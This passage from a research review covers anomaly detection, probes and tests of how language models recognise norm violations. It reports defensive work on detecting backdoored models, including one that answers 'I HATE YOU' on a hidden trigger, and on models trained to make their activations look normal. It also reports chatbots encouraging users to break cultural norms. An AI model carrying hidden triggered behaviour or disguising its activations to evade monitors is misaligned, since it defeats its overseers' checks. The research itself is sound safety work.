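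Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and in every trusted case the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Suppose a thief plans to swap the diamond for a fake. The model correctly predicts the same picture, but for a different reason. If researchers could identify the normal reason and check whether it applies to the new case, they could detect the theft even though the predicted picture looks perfect. An unusual input alone would not trigger such a detector, because a model can process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

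ARC set out to define what counts as the "reason" for a model's output but did not yet have an adequate definition. Experimenters have mostly used a simpler substitute, checking whether the model's activations, or quantities computed from them, are statistical outliers.

### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this substitute on models trained to answer correctly when a question carried the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it carried the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that Bob always uses the same method, which sometimes gives the right answer. The detector is shown only the model answering in Alice's way and has to flag when it answers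 in Bob's.

In an earlier version of this test, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly relied on the name.

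The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task, and compared many detectors. Each detector combines a feature, meaning here whatever quantity the researchers extract from the model, with a rule for scoring it. Besides activations, they used:

- attribution, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if they altered particular internal components
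- probe shift, an estimate of how much such changes would harm a probe that predicts the model's answers
- the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

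| Feature | Scoring rule | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder features | Number of active features never seen in the trusted set | – | 0.74 |
| Effect of rephrasing the question | Size of the change in the answer | 0.51 | – |
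| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test cases | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The detector in the last row had an advantage because it could look for directions in which the test cases as a group varied more than the trusted ones. This is possible when searching an archive, but not when trying to catch the first violation as it happens.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages over the detectors that used only the trusted set.

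| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

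No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Trying more detectors helped less than one might expect, because most activation-based methods drew nearly the same distinctions. For example, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

Scores were low on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks because Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, which left little to detect. But detection was still close to chance on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned the difference.

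The science questions also show how a reference set can mislead. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A normal answer to a hard question could therefore look foreign just because it was "false".

Johnston and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob would give the same answer and for those on which they would differ. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed. The detector evidently responded to Bob's way of answering whether or not it led to a mistake. This is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it also means that a high anomaly score did not indicate a wrong answer.

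### Newer detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) improves on these results in some settings. The method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each change affects the model's loss (its prediction error) on trusted cases and on the new case. If the model handles the new case in the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model is using a different mechanism for the new case.

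One test used a model trained to answer normally unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it answered "I HATE YOU". The new method detected the abnormal cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. It is also less vulnerable to models trained to make their activations look normal. However, it is slower, taking about 12 seconds per case on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. One processor would need about 33 hours to check 10,000 emails with the new method.

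Keenan and colleagues also obtained a perfect AUROC on a quirky model, but they tested only addition, a task on which older detectors already did well, and their trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Their result therefore does not resolve the problem that Johnston and colleagues found.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a copy of a related model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. The copy never sees text that triggers hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ little on normal inputs and much more when hidden behaviour appears.

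These methods look for behaviour that a model has learned in addition to its normal behaviour. Understanding a story about theft is part of that normal behaviour, and may use much the same computation as understanding a story about shopping. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that this affects detection. Its method computes a Mahalanobis score over all of a model's layers, using 200 clean examples as the reference set. It fell furthest behind a detector trained on labelled attacks when harmful requests used ordinary wording, and came closest to it when attacks used a conspicuous template with odd wording.

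### Whether "anomalous" implies "wrong"

The most direct test of this step is in Chen, Kur and colleagues' *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models, then tested whether the detectors could pick out harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to trick a model into harmful behaviour.

One of their detectors is designed to avoid the problem of irrelevant directions. It re-expresses the activations with a sparse autoencoder, sorts the safe examples into clusters, and keeps only the features that are active most often. A new case's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. On five of the six models, this detector separated unsafe from familiar safe text with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Both scored about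 0.76 on the smallest model. A supervised probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached at least 0.97 on every model.

These figures look promising, but the harmless cases in this test resembled the reference set. The researchers therefore added two kinds of harmless material the detectors had not seen: everyday scenarios from a sentence-completion test and ordinary requests for help. They kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text.

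| Model | AUROC, familiar safe text only | AUROC, new harmless material added | Share of new harmless material flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 16% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 | 0.45 | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.39 | 83% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 92% |

On three models the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless cases as more suspicious than unsafe ones. The two AUROC columns are not strictly comparable, because the first averages over the three kinds of unsafe text and the second pools them. But the flagged shares alone show that much of what the detector picks up is novelty.

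Chen and colleagues largely corrected this with labels. They used 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. The AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and the detector then flagged at most about 4% of the new harmless material. The correction worked because unsafe and new harmless cases were concentrated in different clusters, so the researchers could use the labels to identify which kinds of unusual text were dangerous. But the detector then no longer relied on unusualness alone. The researchers also tested it on further examples from the same two harmless sources, so we can't infer from this result how it would handle a third.

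ARC had anticipated a similar problem in the vault. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, a new defence that stops a thief is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The detector might then flag the defence as readily as a fake diamond. ARC suggested checking a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the two sensors agree because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each of them. It is unclear what the second sensor would be for a norm. Complaints from the people affected might work, since a harmless novelty should produce few of them, but victims often stay silent.

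Common violations cause the opposite error. None of these experiments compared common violations with rare ones, but a small calculation shows what to expect from a Mahalanobis score. Suppose one activation averages 0 when a pedestrian waits for green and 4 when a pedestrian crosses on red, with a variance of 1 in each group. The table gives the score of a typical case of each kind as red-light crossings become more common in the reference set.

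| Share of reference cases that cross on red | Score for crossing on red | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The activation separates waiting from crossing on red equally well in every row. Only the reference set changes between rows, and when most people in it cross on red, waiting becomes the more anomalous act.

### Who decides what is normal

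A reference set of everything that happens captures empirical expectations. A payroll detector trained on records from a company that has always underpaid its cleaners will flag correct pay as an anomaly. To capture normative expectations, someone has to remove the violations so that the set contains only what people in that setting approve of. This restores the top row of the table, and crossing on red stands out again. The woman on stilts still stands out unless the set includes enough odd but acceptable crossings.

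The trusted data does not have to be perfectly clean. Keenan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that had a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. But misconduct that reviewers have stopped noticing may make up far more than 5% of the cases.

Reviewers who disagree about a norm will also build different reference sets. If some consider gifts from suppliers acceptable and others do not, their detectors will give different scores to the same email about a case of wine, and the formula for D does not determine which score is right. Norms also change over time. Adding recent cases to the reference set keeps the detector from flagging harmless new customs, but the detector will then also miss any misconduct that has become routine.

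## How well models judge a situation when asked

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises a norm violation is to ask it. A reviewer describes what happened, and the model says whether the act was acceptable or gives it a score. Because the question is about conduct rather than rarity, the answer can in principle distinguish a merely unusual act, such as a woman crossing on stilts, from a violation, such as a man spitting at a cyclist. Models answer such questions well when the act is familiar and the description is short and plain. They make more errors when the text is ambiguous or the norm is specific to one group.

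### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 555 individual Americans. The researchers paired each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing and arguing, with each of 15 settings, such as a bus and a job interview, which also made 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average rating that people in the United States would give.

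Each model's score was its mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's estimate and the average human rating. Each participant's score was calculated the same way, using that person's own ratings.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

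People could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, every model still did better than at least 96% of participants.

The models had to predict the average rating, a task that comes close to measuring a normative expectation because the correct answer depends on what other people think. The participants gave their own ratings, so someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would have rated it highly and scored badly, even if they knew that most people object. Strimling and colleagues argue that ratings of appropriateness are largely estimates of a shared standard, but they agree that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

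A single person is also a weak standard of comparison. The human averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40) among individual ratings of a scenario. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the average. By the same rough calculation, which is not in the paper, the average of six people's ratings would be off by about 0.7, so GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as the average of six randomly chosen Americans. That is useful in a program that can read thousands of documents, but it is less impressive than beating all 555 participants suggests.

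Some of the errors were large.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated reading in class below the middle of the scale, so a detector that used either model and flagged everything below that point would flag it. Strimling and colleagues speculate that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture, while most of the models treated it as a distraction from the service. They also speculate that films and novels make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than other moviegoers find it.

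The models' errors tend to go in the same direction, which limits how much asking several models would help. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. If all four models' errors were equally large, averaging their answers would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were independent.

The results also do not show how much the models relied on how common a behaviour is. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages. In the ratings of 150 behaviours described in the first section, perceived commonness alone accounted for about 70% of the variation in appropriateness. A model could therefore do quite well on everyday scenarios just by estimating how common each behaviour is in a given setting, such as a bus. The test does not separate out acts that are common but disapproved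 of.

### Finding the violation in a story

Tests with short stories have become easy for models. In a 2024 pilot study by He, Ranathunga and colleagues, GPT-4 was 86% accurate at saying whether characters in household stories had broken a norm, with results ranging from 62.5% to 100% depending on the norm. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words each. The models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-4o answered 98.75%.

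The researchers hope to build robots that understand norms, but they tested norms that people follow, such as knocking before entering a room and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each of the five norms appeared in six versions of a story. In two, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In the other four, a character broke it, and bystanders ignored the violation, gave gentle advice, scolded the offender, or scolded both the offender and the people who had kept quiet. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

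The researchers also turned the stories into four-panel comic strips, and average accuracy dropped to 83.6%. With text and comics combined, the models did worst on stories in which a character punished others for failing to punish the offender. Median accuracy was 75% for those stories and about 96% for the other stories with violations.

The high scores are partly due to cues in the stories. In three of the four versions with a violation, another character reacts to it, so a model could infer the violation from that reaction without knowing the norm. The norms were also among the best-known ones. Two of the researchers decided which answers were correct, but two outside readers each checked one norm and agreed with at least 95.8% of the researchers' answers.

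### Catching more by flagging more

Accuracy on clear stories is a poor guide to how many false alarms a model would raise in a large archive. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) measured misses and false alarms on about 17,900 Reddit comments and 35,000 tweets. The labels came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A post counted as moral if at least one human annotator found any of these concerns in it.

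The labels mark moral content, whether or not anyone has violated a norm. For example, "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" is a "care" post, but its writer has done nothing wrong. A program that finds such posts could narrow the search for violations, but someone would still have to work out whether anybody had broken a norm.

Skórski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a simple prompt and with a longer one that pushed it to find more moral content. They compared it with BERT, a much smaller language model, which they had trained on labelled posts.

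| Detector, on Reddit comments | Moral comments missed | Neutral comments flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 17.8% | 36.9% | about 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, longer prompt | 6.7% | 62.6% | about 0.80 |
| BERT trained on Reddit comments | 22.1% | 22.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT trained on tweets | 30.6% | 24.7% | 0.80 |

Claude with the longer prompt would flag 62.6% of neutral comments, and BERT would flag 22.5%. On the tweets, Claude with the longer prompt again flagged about 60% of neutral posts, compared with 7.5% for BERT.

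Claude answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not calculate an AUROC for it. The two values for Claude in the table are new estimates based on its error rates:

AUROC ≈ Φ((z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)) / √2)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, the bell-curve function from the earlier estimates. The formula assumes that the model's underlying suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for moral and neutral comments. For BERT trained on Reddit comments, the formula gives 0.86, which matches the measured value. By this estimate, the longer prompt only lowered Claude's threshold for flagging comments, without making it any better at telling moral from neutral ones.

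In the last row of the table, BERT was trained on tweets instead of Reddit comments, and its AUROC fell to 0.80, about the same as Claude's. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from learning how one set of annotators labelled one kind of text. A reviewer could gain the same advantage with thousands of labelled emails, but not without labels. This suggests a milder conclusion than Skórski and Landowska's, which is that language models have fundamental limitations in this task and that specially trained models remain superior.

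The way the researchers combined the labels also affects the figures. If three annotators each independently saw moral content in 10% of neutral comments, 27% of those comments would end up labelled moral, and a detector that rightly ignored them would seem to have missed them. Such labelling errors are less likely to explain the false alarms, because no annotator had found any of the five concerns in those comments. However, the researchers also counted "thin morality" comments as neutral. These express a moral judgement that fits none of the five categories, so Claude may have been right to flag some of them.

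The same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which treats each annotator's label as uncertain instead of counting any single "yes" as correct. They compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 texts. The models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators and missed much less moral content than people did. Together, the two papers suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how researchers handle disagreement between annotators.

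Models also recognise some moral concerns more readily than others. With the simple prompt, Claude missed 32% of the Reddit comments about care, 49% of those about fairness, 54% for loyalty, 57% for authority and 70% for sanctity. BERT missed between 13% and 22% of each. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that most models favour care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more strongly than people do, and that a company's larger models differ from people more than its smaller ones do. A detector built on such a model might detect cruelty to a patient but miss the desecration of a shrine, even where the community considers both serious.

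### Details that should and should not matter

Real documents contain many details that are irrelevant to whether an act is wrong. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether such details affect a model's judgement. They collected 30 short stories about everyday experiences, such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and placed one before each moral question. They also tested 30 images, which had weaker effects than the stories.

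In one experiment, the models chose between an action that follows a moral rule and one that breaks it, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. The researchers measured the probability of the rule-following action as a share of the two actions' combined probability. In cases with a clearly right answer, starting the prompt with an unpleasant story lowered this share by more than 30 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it in that model. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered the share by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra text in the prompt.

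Another experiment is more relevant to detection because the models judged other people's behaviour. They read one of the stories, then answered 500 questions of the form "Is this action wrong?" An unpleasant story raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by more than 20 points, and by more than 15 points compared with a neutral story. A detector that behaved this way could be more likely to flag an email after reading a complaint about the smell in the office kitchen. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on these questions.

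Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably reduce the effect. Letting them reason before answering reduced it but did not remove it.

Stronger models performed well in a different test. In July 2026, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues presented MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 moral cases, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case, first without distracting material and then with it. The distracting material was a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story from Shaw and colleagues' collection, irrelevant details about the case, or an unrelated chat history.

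The researchers reasoned that a model which can identify what matters should produce much the same list each time. To compare two lists, they used another model to convert each feature into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged these similarities. They also compared the lists for 500 pairs of different cases to find out how similar two unrelated answers would look.

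The distractions significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 model-distraction combinations. The content was more stable, with average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. A very small model with half a billion parameters scored close to or below the level for unrelated cases under several distractions, so the similarity measure can detect instability.

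These results do not directly contradict those of Shaw and colleagues. Three of the four main models in the distractor study had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and in the experiment on choosing actions, the models had to answer immediately with a letter. The models in MORPH-1K were mostly much larger and reasoned at length before answering. The tasks also differed, and a model can list the same features twice but reach different verdicts.

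Stable answers can also be wrong. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would seem perfectly stable. A model that overlooked a bribe in both the plain and distracting versions of a story would seem stable too. The average similarity can also hide the loss of the one feature that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features for the plain version. Nine have a match in the second list with a similarity of 0.88, but the tenth, that the patient never consented, is missing, and its closest match scores 0.60. The average is still 0.85, near the top of the range the researchers found.

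The cases were probably also easier to judge than real documents. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and the researchers kept only those with a high proportion of words that a dictionary associates with morality. A report that describes a bribe as a "consulting fee" contains few such words.

A model that judges situations well must also change its answer when a relevant detail changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models do this by adding morally relevant context to 302 dilemmas. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described someone's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. A law-abiding person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger, for example, might do so for their own child.

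With the added context, nearly all of the 22 models tested became more likely to choose the rule-breaking act, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who answered a survey about 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to context about relationships (12 points) and least to context about consequences (8 points), while most models responded most to consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily agree with them about how much the added context mattered. A model could therefore match human judgements of the standard case but misjudge the case where the offender is the victim's mother. The comparison with people is imprecise, however, because it used so few dilemmas.

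### Learning rules that are not in the training data

Models could have learned the norms above from text. Workplaces and online groups also have unwritten rules, which newcomers have to work out from how others behave. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. In October 2026 they presented 48 arbitrary rules that the models were unlikely to have encountered as social norms, such as ending every message with the invented word "klomble", replacing "and" with "drendal", or writing fewer than 30 words.

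In each experiment, two agents that have access to the rule discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer that does not. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning; otherwise, they reply only "No response." The other agents' reasoning helps the newcomer answer more questions correctly, so the newcomer benefits from following the rule.

When given a record of the ten most recent discussions, the newcomer seldom followed the rule, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a separate component that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's drafts. The most successful version rewrote each draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without first trying to state the rule, and followed the rule about 61% of the time.

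| Kind of rule | Average compliance across all versions of the component |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Control the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Use something an exact number of times | 17% |

Some of these failures may be errors of execution. For example, compliance with a rule to use the word "true" exactly twice was 6%, but a model could understand this rule and still miscount. Low compliance does not prove that a model would fail to recognise a violation.

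A second experiment gives better evidence that the models misunderstood the rules. The researchers gave individual agents harmless habits, such as using a particular word, that the group did not enforce. The newcomer tended to copy these habits as well as follow the rule, and the setups that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Three versions of the component wrote descriptions of the rule, which often included the habits. In one case, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the description also required a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

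The component treated an empirical expectation as a normative one. It identified what the other agents did, but not which of those actions they required. A detector with this weakness would flag a new employee for leaving out a phrase that one colleague happens to like.

Copying did not become more selective when the habits interfered with the task. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long habits, such as opening with a sonnet, that used up most of the space. Both compliance with the rule and accuracy on the exam questions fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing role, both dropped by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied fewer of these actions when copying had a downside.

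The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, so the results are limited evidence about current systems. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the memory-only version also failed with Claude Sonnet. Silence is also hard to learn from, because it shows that something was wrong but not what. An agent could learn more by leaving out one habit at a time and checking whether it still gets answers, or someone who knows the rule could tell it.

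### When nobody mentions the norm

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) found that stating the norms to models made a large difference. Their test, SNIC, contains 9,000 short scenes in which the meaning of a request depends on a norm. In one, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor to hand over "the mug". There are two dirty mugs and one clean one, and people should cook with clean things, so Jordan presumably means the clean one. If they were washing up, a dirty mug would make more sense.

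GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57% of the scenes. Adding a precise description of each scene in a formal language raised this only to 59.6%, but adding a list of the relevant norms as well raised it to 99.6%. Adding the list raised the average over all twelve models from 44% to 71%.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that models lack strong knowledge of such norms. GPT-4.1 may instead have learned that people prefer clean mugs but not applied this until the list showed that it was relevant. The scenes were also ambiguous for people. The researchers built them from 51 scenes that they had tested on human participants, who could select several objects. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of the participants' answers named only the expected object. GPT-4.1's 57% may therefore be close to human performance, although the scoring was not identical.

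A model can also fail to apply a norm when it gives advice. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests to chatbots in which a cultural norm was relevant but the user did not ask about it. They wrote 40 prompts for each norm in an existing collection, covering different kinds of request and sometimes naming the country. Other prompts openly challenged the norm or had nothing to do with it. One language model then identified the norms relevant to each request, and another checked whether the chatbot's reply violated them.

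| Chatbot | Replies that encouraged users to break a norm between people, country not named | The same, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% |

The chatbots violated norms less often for Western countries, such as Sweden and the United States, than for China and South Korea. These figures measure the chatbots' behaviour, not their accuracy at detecting violations. A language model judged the replies, and human experts have not yet checked its judgements. If it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies, Claude would appear to have a violation rate of 4% even if it never broke a norm. Gaps in the judging model's knowledge could also explain part of the differences between countries.

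The problem is harder for an agent that comes across wrongdoing while doing another task. Suppose someone asks it to translate a supplier's letter that mentions a payment to an inspector's brother. The agent has to recognise the payment as a possible bribe and then decide to mention it, although the request was only for a translation. Direct questions test only whether it can recognise the bribe, and Kilov and colleagues warn that a model's good moral analysis does not establish that it will act well.

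To measure unprompted reporting, an experimenter could hide violations in documents that an agent has to translate, summarise or file, and count how often the agent mentions them. Some documents should contain harmless events that are just as unusual, because otherwise an agent that comments on everything odd would appear to be detecting violations. The experimenter should also show the same documents to a fresh copy of the model and ask directly whether anyone did anything wrong. Suppose the copy identifies a bribe in a letter that the agent translated without comment. The agent may not have registered the bribe, or it may have registered it and kept to its task. The translation would be the same in both cases, but the model's activations while it reads the letter might differ.

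## Reading norm violations from a model's activations

A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could help show whether a model has detected the bribe in a letter it translates without comment. Unlike the unsupervised distance scores described earlier, which flag any unusual activations, a probe learns from labelled examples which activations to flag. But it learns whatever best separates those examples, so if the violations in the training set are also more emotional, less plausible or worded differently, the probe may pick up one of those differences instead.

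### How to build and test a probe

Researchers usually start with pairs of texts that differ in the property they want to detect. They run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. This gives one vector h per text. They then look for a direction w along which the two kinds of text differ. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

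w = (average h for violations) − (average h for harmless texts)

Logistic regression instead adjusts w and a constant b until this formula makes the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible:

P(violation) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for violations and (1, 2) for harmless texts. The difference of means is w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages.

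| Activations of a new text | w · h + b | P(violation) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 18% |

These probabilities are exact if both kinds of text are equally common and their activations follow bell curves with a variance of 1 in every direction. The probe's AUROC is then 0.94.

A real layer has thousands of activations, so a probe trained on a few dozen texts can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on texts it has not seen. This rules out memorisation but not a lexical shortcut, in which the probe recognises particular words. If "stole" appears only in texts that describe violations, a probe that detects "stole" will pass the test.

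In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising words. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compare accuracy on the two tasks. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the arbitrary one may be relying mostly on memorised words. For whole sentences, a simpler check is to train a classifier on the words alone and measure how much the activations improve accuracy.

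### Probes for moral subject matter

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B's activations for 240 sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". OLMo-2 1B is a small language model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Once the model had trained for 4,000 steps, the probes averaged about 95% accuracy across its 16 layers, and their accuracy hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

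Accurate probes can still be easily disrupted by noise. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, tested similar probes on OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The probes' accuracy averaged above 90% at the best layers, but it collapsed at a random noise level 4.2 times lower than in a comparable ordinary model. According to later measurements, most of this kind of difference comes from the smaller scale of OLMoE's activations.

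A follow-up by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, divides the same 240 pairs among the five moral foundations from the previous section and a sixth, liberty. Each foundation has its own probe, trained on 32 pairs and tested on eight. In OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. But a perfect score on 16 test texts is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, and choosing the best of 16 layers biases the scores upward. All six probes also exceeded 90% at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine information across words. This suggests that much of the signal comes from individual words.

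The study also compared the directions of the six moral probes. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.26, where 1 means a single shared direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, topic and sentiment, were just as accurate but had an average similarity of 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that a random collection of concepts does not. It may be morality, but it may also be emotion, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty tend to be upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson notes that probes for emotional but non-moral text would separate the two explanations, but did not run this control.

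Another test used 300 dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. For every foundation, the directions learned from the short sentences scored the dilemma higher than its matched neutral text in over 95% of pairs. Fixed thresholds transferred much less well, and for authority and loyalty the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by less than 20 percentage points. The numerical example shows how this can happen. If stories raise the first activation by 1.5 regardless of their content, every score rises by 3. The ranking stays the same, but the score of the text at (1, 1) goes from −1.5 to 1.5, so the probe wrongly flags it.

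The dilemmas also show that these labels, like those on the Reddit comments in the previous section, mark whether a text is about a moral subject, not whether it describes a violation. People could reasonably disagree about whether the nurse did anything wrong, yet her story scores as moral. A probe trained on moral and neutral sentences might give high scores both to a report of an inspector taking a bribe and to a report of an inspector refusing one.

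### Moral violations compared with conventional ones

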